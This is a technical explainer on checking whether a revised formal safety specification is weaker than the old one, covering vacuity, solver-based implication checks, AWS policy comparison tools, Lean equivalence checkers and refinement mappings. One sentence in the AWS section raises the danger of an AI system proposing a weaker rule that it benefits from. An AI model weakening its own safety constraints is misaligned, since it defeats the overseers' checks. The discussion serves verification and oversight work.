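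A small library for reading a stream of bytes illustrates this. The test program opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof correctly shows that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. But the library limits each read to the total length of the stream rather than to the bytes remaining, so a program that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end.

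The proof is not vacuous, because the read happens. The environment alone doesn't guarantee the property either, because a library that mishandled the first read would crash. The property "never crashes" is strong enough, but the test program acts as the environment model and represents only one kind of user. Lim and colleagues replace it with a program that can turn its input into any legal sequence of calls. Across 29 libraries, the original programs called an average of 22.1% of the available functions, and the replacements called 89.3%. These figures understate the difference, since a program can call every function but only in one order.

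Anyone who revises a world model therefore has to compare both the specification and the assumptions about the environment. Pooling the assumptions first can make the comparison unreliable. In Shashank's system, independent language models each formalise a requirement and its assumptions, and a tool tests whether the results agree. An early version pooled the models' assumptions before this test, and an assumption that only one model had made then hid a disagreement. This caused the only false assurances that version gave.

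### Does the verdict survive a change of variables?

Comparing vacuity checks run before and after the revision can reveal a weaker specification only if the verdict does not depend on irrelevant details of the model. Under the older definitions of vacuity, the verdict sometimes does depend on such details.

Take a robot that is parked with its emergency stop pressed, in a model where no variable ever changes. The rule is that once the emergency stop is on, it stays on:

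G(estop → X estop)

Under the definition of Beer and colleagues, extended to both occurrences of estop at once, estop has no effect if the rule still holds whatever formula replaces it. Nothing in the model changes over time, so every formula over its variables is either always true or always false. Any replacement therefore satisfies the rule, so the rule is vacuous. If the model gains an unrelated variable, lights, for warehouse lights that go on and off, then replacing estop with lights gives G(lights → X lights), which fails. The rule is no longer vacuous, although nothing about the emergency stop has changed.

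Splitting a variable adds variables to a model, so this defect would complicate a before-and-after comparison. Armoni and colleagues found a second defect. Adding an operator for "at the previous step" to the logic can make a vacuous formula non-vacuous, again because there are more replacements to choose from.

Their remedy, trace vacuity, is the test with a fresh variable x that the previous section described for parts of mixed polarity. Since x can take any value at every position of every trace, the result does not depend on the model's vocabulary. An x that is true at the first position and false at the second violates G(x → X x), so the emergency-stop rule is not vacuous, whether or not the model includes the lights. They rejected a version in which x must have the same value whenever the model returns to the same state, because its result depends on how many states the model uses to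 represent the same behaviour and because it takes far more computation.

For many safety rules the choice of definition makes no difference. If a part has only one polarity, all these definitions agree. That applies to P, Q and N. But a translation can introduce mixed polarity where there was none. Suppose an engineer decides that only people in the direction of travel count, and adds a variable, reverse, that is true when the robot drives backwards:

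G(((reverse ∧ near_rear) ∨ (¬reverse ∧ near_front)) → ¬fast)

Here reverse is negative in one place and positive in the other, so testing it requires a fresh variable.

Gurfinkel and Chechik made the robustness requirement precise. Two models are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, indefinitely, with the same values for the variables they share. No formula of ordinary temporal logic can distinguish such models. Under their definition, bisimulation vacuity, a part of a formula has no effect if it has none in the given model or in any model bisimilar to it. Bisimilar models therefore receive the same verdict, so adding an independent component such as the lights, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged, cannot change the verdict.

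Bisimulation vacuity and trace vacuity are equivalent for linear temporal logic. They differ for logics that can describe alternative futures, for example "wherever the robot is, it could still get back to its charger". In those logics, detecting bisimulation vacuity can be exponentially harder than model checking, but it is in the same complexity class as model checking for formulas that only describe what holds in all possible futures.

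### Comparing verdicts after a split or a merge

A split or a merge usually changes how much detail the model contains, rather than just adding an independent component. One model simulates another if it can match all of the other's behaviour, possibly with extra behaviour of its own. The simulating model is coarser, and engineers often verify a coarse model because it is smaller.

Gurfinkel and Chechik prove that if a linear-time formula is vacuous in the coarser model, it is also vacuous in the finer one. Vacuity in the coarser model means that some part of the formula can be replaced by x and every trace will satisfy the result, however x behaves. Every trace of the finer model matches a trace of the coarser model on the shared variables, so it satisfies the result too.

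The converse is false. Suppose a detailed model of the night shift includes locked doors, so nobody can get in, and a coarser model omits the locks. In the coarser model, a visitor enters, the robot slows down, and P passes with an interesting witness. The detailed model has no such trace, so P is vacuous there. An engineer who gets a witness from a coarse model should therefore check that the finer model can produce it too.

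To apply the theorem to a revision, both models need the same formula. After a split, the engineer can add near to the new model as an abbreviation for near_front ∨ near_rear and check P in both. After revision B, which merges slow and fast into moving, the engineer can instead add moving to the old model as an abbreviation for slow ∨ fast, and check the new formula G(near → ¬moving) in both. Assume that the formula passes in both models and that the revision changed nothing except the level of detail. Then the theorem constrains how the verdict can change:

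| Revision | From vacuous (old model) to not vacuous (new model) | From not vacuous (old model) to vacuous (new model) |
|---|---|---|
| Split: new model is finer | impossible | possible, because the old model may have hidden the vacuity |
| Merge: new model is coarser | possible, because the new model may hide the vacuity | impossible |

An "impossible" change is useful to detect because it means that one of the assumptions is wrong. If P was vacuous before a split but not afterwards, the new model must contain behaviour that the old one lacked. For example, people might now be able to enter the warehouse at night. That may be a deliberate improvement, but somebody should confirm it.

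The "possible" changes are harder to interpret. A vacuity that appears after a split may come from a mistake in the new model, or it may have been there all along. A vacuity that disappears after a merge may only be hidden. A revision often adds behaviour and detail together, such as a new rear sensor that can fail. Neither model then simulates the other, so the table does not apply.

An unchanged verdict is the least informative result when the formulas differ, as with P before the split and N after it.

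## How is one specification shown to imply another over the same variables?

A vacuity check takes the new specification and a model. A strength comparison takes the new specification and the old one. If both use the same variables, the comparison comes down to a search for a counterexample. A tool asks whether any trace satisfies

N ∧ ¬P

If there is none, N is no weaker than P. If there is one, the tool prints it.

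The two translations from revision A are the exact Q = G((near_front ∨ near_rear) → ¬fast) and the weaker N = G(near_front → ¬fast). Calling Q exact assumes the correspondence between old and new variables. To check whether N implies Q, the tool searches for a trace that satisfies N ∧ ¬Q. It would print one in which the robot is fast with a person behind it, and anyone who knows the warehouse can judge whether that matters.

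Q and N are invariants, which makes the search easier. G a implies G b exactly when every state that satisfies a also satisfies b, because a state that satisfies a and violates b would be a counterexample if it repeated forever. For Q and N, a tool only has to check twelve states. For larger models it uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true/false variables that make a formula true. SMT solvers also handle numbers, text and other data. If the specifications use the distance to the nearest person directly, an SMT solver can show that G(distance < 1 → ¬fast) does not imply G(distance < 2 → ¬fast) by returning a counterexample with a fast robot at a distance of 1.5 metres.

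### Searching for a counterexample over time

Comparing specifications that relate different steps requires searching through sequences of states. For example, R = G(near → X stopped) is incomparable with P = G(near → ¬fast). An automata-based tool shows in three stages that R does not imply P.

1. It turns R into an automaton that reads a trace step by step. Here two automaton states are enough, "free" and "must stop now". A step with a person near leads to "must stop now", and from there the automaton can continue only if the robot is stopped.
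2. It turns ¬P into a second automaton, which stays in "waiting" until the robot is fast with a person near and then stays in "seen" forever.
3. It runs the two side by side and looks for a path that reaches "seen" and can then continue forever.

Such a path exists. At the first step the robot is fast and a person is near, so the automata move to "must stop now" and "seen". From the second step on, the robot is stopped and alone, and the pair of automata can stay in "free" and "seen" forever. R therefore does not imply P. With G(near → stopped) in place of R, the first automaton cannot continue after any step in which the robot is fast near a person, so the pair cannot reach "seen" and the implication holds.

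Every satisfiable formula of linear temporal logic has a satisfying trace that consists of a finite beginning followed by a loop, so a person can read the whole counterexample even though the trace is infinite.

An engineer who already has a model checker can also use it for the comparison. *Fast LTL Satisfiability Checking by SAT Solvers* (2014) describes the method, which is to check the negated formula against a universal model, in which every trace is possible. To compare strength, the engineer checks N → P against that model.

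### How hard is the search?

Deciding whether a formula of linear temporal logic has a satisfying trace is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory is enough, but no known algorithm always runs in polynomial time. The automaton for a formula can have exponentially many states, but a tool can generate them as needed instead of storing them all. According to *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (2017), the problem remains PSPACE-hard for formulas with a single variable, so reducing the number of variables does not remove the worst case.

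In practice, solvers handle many realistic requirements. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) tests two methods, one of them an SMT solver, on a collection that includes 63 requirement sets adapted from NASA and Boeing projects. The SMT solver did better on some of these sets, possibly because they mostly describe single states rather than timing.

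Showing that one specification implies another can take longer than showing that it doesn't, because the tool has to rule out every counterexample trace instead of finding one. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (2026) gives this as the likely reason for some slow runs with the BLACK solver, which finds satisfying traces more easily than it proves that none exist.

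The search may never end once formulas compare numbers at different times, as in "while a person is near, the robot never goes faster than it did one step earlier". *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) studies such formulas over finite traces. The general problem is semi-decidable, even if the arithmetic within a single state is decidable. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces* (2022) gives a procedure that always finds a satisfying trace if one exists, but may run forever if none does. Applied to N ∧ ¬P, the procedure would eventually detect a weaker N, but it might never confirm that N is no weaker. The 2023 paper identifies several restricted classes of formulas for which the search always ends.

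*TREBL* (2025) notes that temporal logics cannot be complete if they include first-order logic, with its "for all" and "there exists". Every proof system for such a logic therefore fails to prove some true implications between specifications.

### Specifications that are too strong

The specification "false" implies every P, so it always passes the comparison. A tool can catch this by checking that at least one trace satisfies N. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) describes how to find the parts that contradict each other in a specification that no trace satisfies.

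A specification can be satisfiable and still useless. G stopped implies P, and a robot that never moves satisfies it. The reverse check, whether P implies N, reveals that N forbids more than P did. Two implication checks give four possible results, here for candidates N compared with P = G(near → ¬fast):

| Candidate N | N implies P | P implies N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(fast → ¬near) | yes | yes | equivalent |
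| G(near → stopped) | yes | no | stronger |
| G((near ∧ X near) → ¬fast) | no | yes | weaker |
| G(near → X stopped) | no | no | incomparable |

A stronger result can be correct. After revision B merged slow and fast, any safe translation had to be stronger than P. The tool can print a trace that P allows and N forbids, such as one where the robot moves slowly past a person. Somebody then has to decide whether the warehouse needs that behaviour. An engineer can also write down a necessary scenario, such as a completed delivery with people in the aisle, and check whether N allows it.

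### AWS's check for new access

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, compares the strength of its customers' access policies on a large scale. These policies define who may perform which action on which resource. A policy works like an invariant, except that it allows or forbids single requests instead of states. A new policy is no weaker than the old one if it permits no request that the old one refused. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces such comparisons back two decades, to a tool called Margrave.

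Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, the tool behind AWS's comparisons, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova turns each policy into a formula over the requester, the action, the resource and any further conditions, then uses SMT solvers to check whether one formula implies the other. In their example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Y permits everything that X permits, so X's formula implies Y's. The reverse does not hold, because Y also lets strangers read the class roster.

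AWS offers this comparison to customers as CheckNoNewAccess. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the existing policy lets users start and stop a virtual machine only if the machine's "owner" tag matches their name. The new version omits this condition, so the check returns FAIL. A customer can run the check automatically on every proposed change and post the result for the reviewer.

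The problem Zelkova solves is also PSPACE-complete, because policies can contain wildcards, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer, since small changes to a formula can make a solver run forever. *CloudSec* (2023) reports that the solver Z3 hung when comparing two simple policies, while another solver, cvc5, proved that one was less permissive.

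If no solver finishes, Zelkova returns "unknown". According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, CheckNoNewAccess treats an undecided comparison as a failure, so a harmless change may need manual review. Passing undecided comparisons would be risky, because a weaker version could pass just by being hard to analyse. This matters more if an AI system that benefits from a weaker rule proposes the change. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes this danger.

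CheckNoNewAccess uses only the text of the two policies, so it cannot compare access that depends on, for instance, which accounts belong to which organisation.

It also compares only one policy with another, while a real request may depend on several. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, give the example of a user role called Ace that wants to read a photo stored in another account. The photo's policy grants access to Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace. Neither that policy nor Ace's own is enough alone to let Ace in, but together they are, because the account passes its access on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues show that combining the policies' separate verdicts with "and" and "or" cannot give the right answer in all such cases, and they built a model of the whole decision process instead.

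Comparing two versions of a policy in isolation can miss a weakening. Suppose Ace's policy grants nothing and denies access to one file, and an update deletes the denial. Neither version permits anything by itself, so a comparison of permitted requests finds no change. But if the file is in Ace's own account and the file's own policy grants Ace access by name, deleting the denial lets Ace in. A robot's specification can have the same problem if another rule or an assumption determines when the specification applies.

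AWS also has an open-source tool for the Cedar policy language that checks both directions and returns one of the four results in the table above. In AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three simpler ones. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because a rule that blocks access to private photos now also blocks their owners. CheckNoNewAccess would have passed this change. The Cedar tool also warns if a policy set refuses every request for some action, which is the counterpart of a specification equivalent to "false".

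### One-way implication between hardware assertions

Partial credit for one-way implication can mislead if it ignores the direction. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to write hardware assertions from English descriptions, then used a commercial verification tool to compare each answer with an engineer's reference. An answer counted as correct if it was equivalent to the reference, and as partially correct if either implied the other. On 79 assertions from human-written testbenches, GPT-4o, the best model at the time, got 45.6% exactly right, and 58.2% with partial credit.

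GPT-4o was asked for an assertion requiring that whenever data enters a queue, data eventually leaves it. It used the "weak" form of "eventually", which in SystemVerilog, the language of these assertions, fails only if some finite part of a trace already rules out success. Without a deadline that can never happen, since data might still leave the queue later, so the assertion forbids nothing. It still earned partial credit because the tool found that the reference implied it. A safety comparison should therefore accept only answers that imply the reference.

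More recently, Shashank's system has made such comparisons between independent language models' formal versions of a hardware requirement. Much recent work on judging AI-written formal statements concerns mathematics, where the comparison has a problem that also affects safety specifications.

### When background facts prove too much

So far, the solver has used only logic, arithmetic and the meaning of the data. A prover can usually also use background facts, such as a library of theorems or a model of the system. If these facts prove P, they also prove N → P for every N, because an implication is true whenever its "then" part is true. If they prove N as well, they also prove that N and P are equivalent.

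Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*. Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, now has proofs of both 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem, so the two can be proved equivalent in Lean. The proof in each direction cites the existing theorem for the conclusion and doesn't use the assumption.

For the robot, using the verified model as a background fact can hide a weakened specification. Suppose every trace of the model M satisfies P. A comparison relative to M looks for a trace of M that satisfies N and violates P, and no such trace exists, whatever N is. Even the specification "true", which forbids nothing, counts as no weaker than P. Two specifications that both hold in a verified system can't be ranked relative to that system.

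An engineer could easily make the mistake of adding the verified model to the comparison, because a comparison without any model may produce counterexamples that the real robot could never produce. Adding the model removes those, but it also removes counterexamples that show real differences between the specifications. For example, if a governor keeps the robot at slow or below, all rules of the form "never fast when ..." are equivalent relative to that model. The difference between Q and N reappears when somebody removes the governor.

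Better provers make the problem worse. The program BEq+ accepts two mathematical statements as equivalent if it can derive each from the other. When Yu and colleagues ran it on 2,236 pairs that people had labelled inequivalent, it accepted 2 with its standard search and 16 when a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, helped find proofs. It accepted 94–96% of 50 pairs chosen because both statements were provable but unrelated.

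### SemantEq restricts how a proof may proceed

In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) respond by restricting which proofs count. They permit four kinds of step and call two statements equivalent only if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other.

- Logical rearrangement changes the form of a statement without adding or removing any of its basic claims, for example by turning "if A then B" into "if not B then not A".
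- Bridge rewriting replaces one expression by another that a library theorem equates with it.
- A change of variables adds an unused variable or puts a specific term in place of a general one.
- Structural weakening removes content, for example by dropping one of two claims joined by "and", or by adding a condition under which the claim holds.

Each step preserves implication, so a chain from one statement to another also proves that the first implies the second. The method is for mathematics, but the robot's specifications can illustrate it if G is written as "for every time step t". Q requires that, at every t, the robot is not fast if somebody is in front or behind. This can be rearranged into two rules, one about people in front and one about people behind. Dropping the second rule leaves N. No chain leads from N to Q, because N does not imply Q.

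Li and colleagues built SemantEq-Eval, a program that searches for such chains, and added four audits of the proofs it finds. The audits examine the proof term, the complete object that Lean checks, because a proof script can mention an assumption that the proof does not use. One audit repeats the successful steps without the assumption and rejects the proof if it still works. Another rejects a direction if the program can prove, without the assumption, a part of the conclusion that is not stated in the assumption. The other two check which kinds of theorem the proof uses and whether it derives its conclusion from a contradiction.

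Li and colleagues tested SemantEq-Eval on ProofNetVerif, a benchmark that pairs reference statements with candidate translations. On 1,303 test pairs, every pair it accepted was equivalent (100% precision), and it accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs (recall). BEq+ had 95.8% precision and 61.8% recall. These figures use labels that Li and colleagues revised, changing 102 from equivalent to non-equivalent. They reviewed 88 of these pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. Under the original labels, SemantEq-Eval's recall is 51.4%, but its precision is still 100% and it still beats BEq+ on both measures.

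In a separate test with 100 non-equivalent pairs, the full program accepted none, the search without audits accepted 35, and BEq+ accepted 54. In 18 of the pairs, one statement had an extra claim that was easy to prove. Without the audit for independently provable parts, the program accepted 15 of these 18.

Li and colleagues then used four prompts to have a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, write proofs for 407 equivalent and 104 non-equivalent pairs. The model proved both directions for 43 of the non-equivalent pairs when the prompt asked for the shortest proof, and for 45 when it required only correctness. Lean accepted all these proofs. A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, checked the proof terms and accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs under any prompt. Under the best prompt, which told the model to derive every part of the conclusion from the assumption, the audit program accepted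 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%).

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the 104 pairs were under review partly because the audit had certified them in at most one direction, so they were less likely to include a non-equivalent pair that the audit had wrongly accepted. Li and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the definition. A bridge theorem may have its own conditions, and if the library can prove them freely, bridges can connect any two statements that the library proves equivalent. Their programs restrict this, but an acceptance is still evidence rather than proof that two statements make the same claim.

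For safety specifications, one-way results may be more useful than equivalence verdicts, because a safety team only needs to know that the new specification implies the old one. Under the best prompt, the audit certified one direction of implication for 67 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, indicating which statement in each of those pairs is at least as strong as the other.

### Comparing parts, and comparing consequences

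Yu and colleagues restrict the comparison differently. Their structure-aware equivalence compares the "if" clauses of two statements, then the "then" clauses, using the same matching of variables for both. Neither comparison may assume the "if" clauses. Two statements without "if" clauses are equivalent only if they state matching relations between equal quantities. This rules out the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, because the two statements have no corresponding parts.

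The ACE program returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "inconclusive", and it needs a proof for either of the first two unless the structures rule out a match. It accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs, but of the 787 pairs that people judged to be faithful translations, it accepted only 56.5–58.6% and certified about 32% as inequivalent. The definition rejects even G(fast → ¬near) as a rewording of G(near → ¬fast), because the two clauses have swapped places.

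It would also reject a new specification that is stricter than the old one. A one-way version for safety could require the old "if" clause to imply the new one, and the new "then" clause to imply the old one. The new rule would then be guaranteed to cover every case the old one did and require at least as much. This version would still miss some valid implications, including the swapped rule.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares consequences instead by testing a formal statement against a set of related statements, called probes. The forward fingerprint is the set of probes that the statement implies, and the backward fingerprint is the set of probes that imply it. Both are necessary because a statement that is too strong still implies everything the intended one does, so the forward fingerprint alone cannot reveal the error. The backward fingerprint alone likewise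 misses a statement that is too weak. Since the probes come from the original English text, the method needs no formal reference. On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs, it detected 89.6% of faulty translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of correct ones.

The background-facts trap applies here too, because Mohammad and Sheikh define equivalence as provability in the whole library. If two statements are both provable in the library, both follow from every probe and both imply every probe that is a theorem, so a perfect prover would give them identical fingerprints. In practice, the limit of 30 seconds per query may make their fingerprints differ. The method also misses what Mohammad and Sheikh call convention drift, in which a symbol follows a different convention from the source but every probe gives the same result. Revision C, which redefines near as "within 1 metre", is an example if near is a bare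 symbol.

### Which background facts should a safety comparison allow?

A reasonable rule for the robot is to allow a fact only if it would stay true with any controller installed. This allows arithmetic, definitions and facts about what the variables mean, such as that the robot has exactly one speed at a time. It excludes the controller's own rules and anything engineers have proved about the current system, including P and N.

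Assumptions about the surroundings can change between versions, so they should be part of the specifications rather than being treated as background facts. If the old assumptions are A and the new ones are B, the comparison should test whether B → N implies A → P. Suppose the new model assumes that nobody walks behind the robot. Treating this as a background fact removes every counterexample to the claim that N implies Q, but including it in the new specification keeps them, because a trace with a person behind a fast robot violates B and therefore satisfies B → N, but still violates Q.

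To check whether the background facts alone decide the result, the engineer runs the solver once more without N and asks whether those facts allow any trace that violates P. If they allow none, every candidate would pass and the comparison is worthless. Repeating this check for each part of the old specification is safer. For example, the background facts might include a proved theorem that the current robot is never fast with someone behind it. Violations of Q would still be possible, since a person might be in front, so checking Q as a whole would not reveal the problem. But the theorem alone would prove the part of Q about a person behind the robot, which would hide the fault in N.

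Giving the solver too few facts produces false alarms. Suppose a model stores stopped, slow and fast as three separate true/false variables. G(near → (stopped ∨ slow)) should imply P, but without further facts the solver returns a counterexample in which the robot is both slow and fast. Adding the fact that exactly one of the three is true removes this counterexample. CheckNoNewAccess has the same limitation with organisation membership. The faithful translations that ACE rejects show how many valid rewordings a strict rule can lose.

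These errors are easier to handle than the opposite kind. Removing facts can never turn a failed comparison into a pass, so an engineer can start with very few and add one only when a counterexample is impossible for any robot in that warehouse. A reviewer needs to see the list of added facts, because one that may be false, such as "nobody walks behind the robot", would remove a counterexample just as effectively as "the robot has one speed at a time". SemantEq-ProofAudit similarly records the library facts it allows outside its four kinds of step.

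## How can specifications over different variables be compared?

Comparing N = G(near_front → ¬fast) with Q was easy because both use the new variables. But an engineer who already had Q, the correct translation, would not need to check N. The engineer instead has P = G(near → ¬fast), which uses the old variables.

Running a solver on N ∧ ¬P returns a useless trace in which the robot is fast, near is true, and near_front and near_rear are both false. Nothing in the two formulas connects near to the other variables, so near can be true at any time. Q fails in the same way. A candidate passes only if it forbids the robot from ever going fast.

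If two specifications N and P have no variables in common, N implies P only if N allows no traces or P forbids none, regardless of what else they specify. Otherwise, combining any trace that N allows with any trace that P forbids, step by step, gives a trace that satisfies N and violates P.

In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, Abadi and Lamport (1988) give the example of a register. One specification requires it to start at the integer −3, and another requires it to start with the bits 1111100. Whether the two agree depends on the encoding. The bits stand for −3 in ones' complement, where flipping every bit negates a number, but for −4 in two's complement, which most computers use.

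### Adding a correspondence

A correspondence is a formula that contains both old and new variables and states which of their values describe the same situation. For revision A it is

C = near ↔ (near_front ∨ near_rear)

(The letter C is unrelated to revision C.) The tool now checks whether N ∧ G(C) implies P by searching for a trace that satisfies N ∧ G(C) ∧ ¬P. Such a trace gives values to all the variables, so it contains an old trace and a new trace that match at every step. If the search finds no such trace, P allowed every old trace that matches a new trace allowed by N.

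In the example of the two warehouses, the correspondence supplies the information that a vacuity check lacked. N passes in the warehouse where near only ever meant "a person in front", because the correspondence there is near ↔ near_front. N fails in the other warehouse, where the correspondence is the formula above. Somebody has to know which correspondence is true, because the solver assumes the one it is given without checking it.

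Suppose nobody remembers whether near covered people behind the robot. The engineer can then write a looser correspondence:

(near_front → near) ∧ (near → (near_front ∨ near_rear))

This leaves the value of `near` undetermined when the only person nearby is behind the robot. N fails under this correspondence and Q passes. Loosening a correspondence adds pairs of matching traces, so it can add counterexamples but never remove any. An engineer in doubt should therefore prefer the looser version and accept some false alarms.

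### The three revisions

In revision A, all the formulas are invariants, so a tool can compare them state by state. The correspondence determines the value of near, which leaves twelve combined states. N allows ten of these, but P forbids one of the ten, the state where the robot is fast and the only person nearby is behind it. Q allows none of the states that P forbids. The reverse check, whether P ∧ G(C) implies Q, also passes, so Q is an exact translation.

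Revision B merges slow and fast into moving, so the correspondence is moving ↔ (slow ∨ fast). The candidate G(near → ¬moving) passes. The lax candidate G(near → (stopped ∨ moving)) fails, because a new trace in which the robot moves near a person matches an old trace in which it is fast near a person. The same new trace also matches one in which the robot is slow, which P allowed. There are two ways to treat a new trace that matches both allowed and forbidden old traces:

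- The weakest safe version of P allows a new trace only if P allowed every old trace that matches it. A candidate passes the check exactly when it implies this version.
- The strongest consequence of P in the new variables allows a new trace if P allowed at least one old trace that matches it.

An exact translation exists only if the weakest safe version and the strongest consequence are equivalent. In revision B, the weakest safe version is G(near → ¬moving), but the strongest consequence is "true" because any movement might have been slow, so there is no exact translation.

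Revision C changes near from "within 2 metres" to "within 1 metre" but leaves the text of P alone, so the check passes if the solver treats near as one variable. The engineer has to give the two meanings different names and relate them, for example through the distance d to the nearest person:

(near_old ↔ d < 2) ∧ (near_new ↔ d < 1)

The solver can now return a counterexample with a fast robot and a person at 1.5 metres. Neither specification mentions d, but including it makes the counterexample easier to read. Using the formula near_new → near_old instead would give the same result, with a counterexample that shows only that near_old is true and near_new is false.

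| Revision | Weakest safe version of P | Strongest consequence of P |
|---|---|---|
| A: near split in two | G((near_front ∨ near_rear) → ¬fast) | the same |
| B: slow and fast merged | G(near → ¬moving) | true |
| C: near redefined | G ¬fast | G(near_new → ¬fast) |

In revision C, the unchanged text is the strongest consequence of P. It follows from the old rule, but a safe replacement has to imply the old rule. The only safe rule in the new variables is that the robot never goes fast, because somebody could still be 1.5 metres away when near_new is false. The new model needs a variable that distinguishes a person at 1.5 metres from one at 5 metres to allow a more useful rule.

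It is therefore safest to rename every old variable before the comparison, even those that seem unchanged. The engineer can add a formula such as fast_old ↔ fast_new once somebody has confirmed that the two variables mean the same thing.

### Building a translation from polarity

The correspondence can also guide the translation. For each old variable in P, the engineer finds two formulas in the new variables: a broad one that is true whenever the old variable is true, and a narrow one that is true only when the old variable is true. The engineer then replaces each negative occurrence of the old variable (one under an odd number of negations) with the broad formula, and each positive occurrence with the narrow one. The result, T, is never weaker than P.

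1. Take any trace that satisfies G(C). At every position of this trace, the narrow version implies the old variable, which implies the broad version.
2. The polarity rule behind vacuity detection also works within a single trace, so narrowing a positive part or broadening a negative one gives a formula that implies the original.
3. If the engineer replaces the occurrences one at a time, each new formula implies the previous one on this trace. The last formula is T, so T implies P on this trace.
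4. The same holds for every trace that satisfies G(C), so T ∧ G(C) implies P.

Both near and fast occur negatively in P, so each must be replaced by a formula that is at least as broad. In revision A, near becomes near_front ∨ near_rear, which gives Q. Replacing near with near_front alone is too narrow and gives the faulty N. In revision B, fast becomes moving. In revision C, the only formula over near_new that is broad enough to replace near_old is "true", so the method gives G ¬fast. In each case the result is the weakest safe version.

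Positive occurrences work the other way round. P can also be written as G(near → (stopped ∨ slow)), in which slow is positive. After revision B, the only formula in the new variables that guarantees the robot is slow is "false", so the translation is G(near → stopped), which again forbids all movement near people.

"True" is always a broad version and "false" is always a narrow one, so the method always produces something. But the result can be stricter than necessary. Suppose another rule requires the robot to keep moving in doorways:

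G(doorway → (slow ∨ fast))

After revision B, replacing slow and fast separately with "false" gives G ¬doorway, which forbids the robot from ever entering a doorway. But slow ∨ fast is equivalent to moving, so replacing the whole disjunction with moving gives G(doorway → moving). It therefore helps to look for the largest part of a formula that has an exact counterpart before replacing single variables.

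### Refinement mappings

In revision A, the correspondence defines the old variable by an expression in the new ones. The engineer can substitute this expression for the old variable in P to get Q, then check whether N implies Q. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) explains how to do this in TLA+, a specification language based on temporal logic, and traces the idea to a 1972 paper by Tony Hoare.

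Their example is a server that receives integers and reports whether each one is the largest or smallest so far. One specification stores the set of all integers received, and another stores only the minimum and maximum. To show that the first implements the second, the engineer replaces min in the second with "the smallest member of the set, or infinity if the set is empty", and replaces max similarly. The resulting implication contains only the first specification's variables. An engineer can prove it with the TLA+ proof system, or test it on a finite set of integers with the TLA+ model checker.

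Abadi and Lamport call such a translation of states a refinement mapping. In their framework, a specification consists of a state machine, which determines the possible initial states and steps, and a supplementary property, usually about what must eventually happen. Some parts of the state are externally visible and others are internal. A function from the states of a lower-level specification to those of a higher-level one is a refinement mapping if it meets four conditions:

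- It leaves the visible part of every state unchanged.
- It maps initial states to initial states.
- It maps every step of the lower-level machine to a step of the higher-level machine, or to no change.
- It maps every behaviour that the lower-level specification allows to one that satisfies the supplementary property of the higher-level one.

The first three conditions concern only single states and steps, so checking them doesn't require reasoning about whole traces. If all four conditions hold, the higher-level specification allows every visible behaviour of the lower-level one. Both specifications must have the same visible states. Abadi and Lamport assume that somebody has translated these states beforehand, so their method also depends on a correspondence.

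The condition on visible states is essential. *Eternity Variables to Prove Simulation of Specifications* (Hesselink, 2018) describes one counter that cycles through 0 to 19 and another that cycles through 0 to 12. The function min(j, 12) is a refinement mapping from the larger counter to the smaller one. It leaves values up to 12 unchanged and maps higher values to 12. While the larger counter goes from 12 to 19, the smaller one stays at 12, and then both return to 0. The mapping is valid because nothing in the example is visible. If the counter's value were visible, the condition would rule out this mapping.

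Refinement also requires less than the check with G(C), because for every new trace, only at least one choice of the old internal values has to give an allowed old trace. This is reasonable for internal records like the server's minimum and maximum, but it would be dangerous for a robot's speed. If an engineer treated the old speed as internal in revision B, a mapping could turn every moving state into a slow one, and the lax rule would pass even though the real robot might be fast. The two checks give the same result if the correspondence gives each new state exactly one old counterpart, as in revision A.

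### When the new state contains too little information

Sometimes the current values of the new variables don't determine an old variable, but the trace as a whole does. Suppose the new robot model stores position instead of speed. The engineer can't tell from the current position whether the robot is fast, but can tell by comparing it with the position one step earlier. The engineer can therefore add a history variable, which is one kind of auxiliary variable, to record the previous position without affecting the robot.

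Lamport and Merz (2020), in *Prophecy Made Simple*, give the example of a system that outputs the average of all the numbers it has received. One specification stores the sum and the count, and the other stores the whole sequence. The sum and the count can be computed from the sequence, but the sequence can't be recovered from them, so mapping the first specification to the second requires a history variable that records the inputs.

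Even in the easier direction, their proof needs more than the obvious substitution. The substitution works in every state that the system can reach, but one of the conditions fails in some unreachable states, for example where the sequence contains a marker instead of a number. The proof therefore also needs an invariant that excludes those states. The invariant is safe to assume because it follows from the lower-level specification, which is already on the left of the implication. In the robot's case, anything that follows from N can be safely assumed for the same reason.

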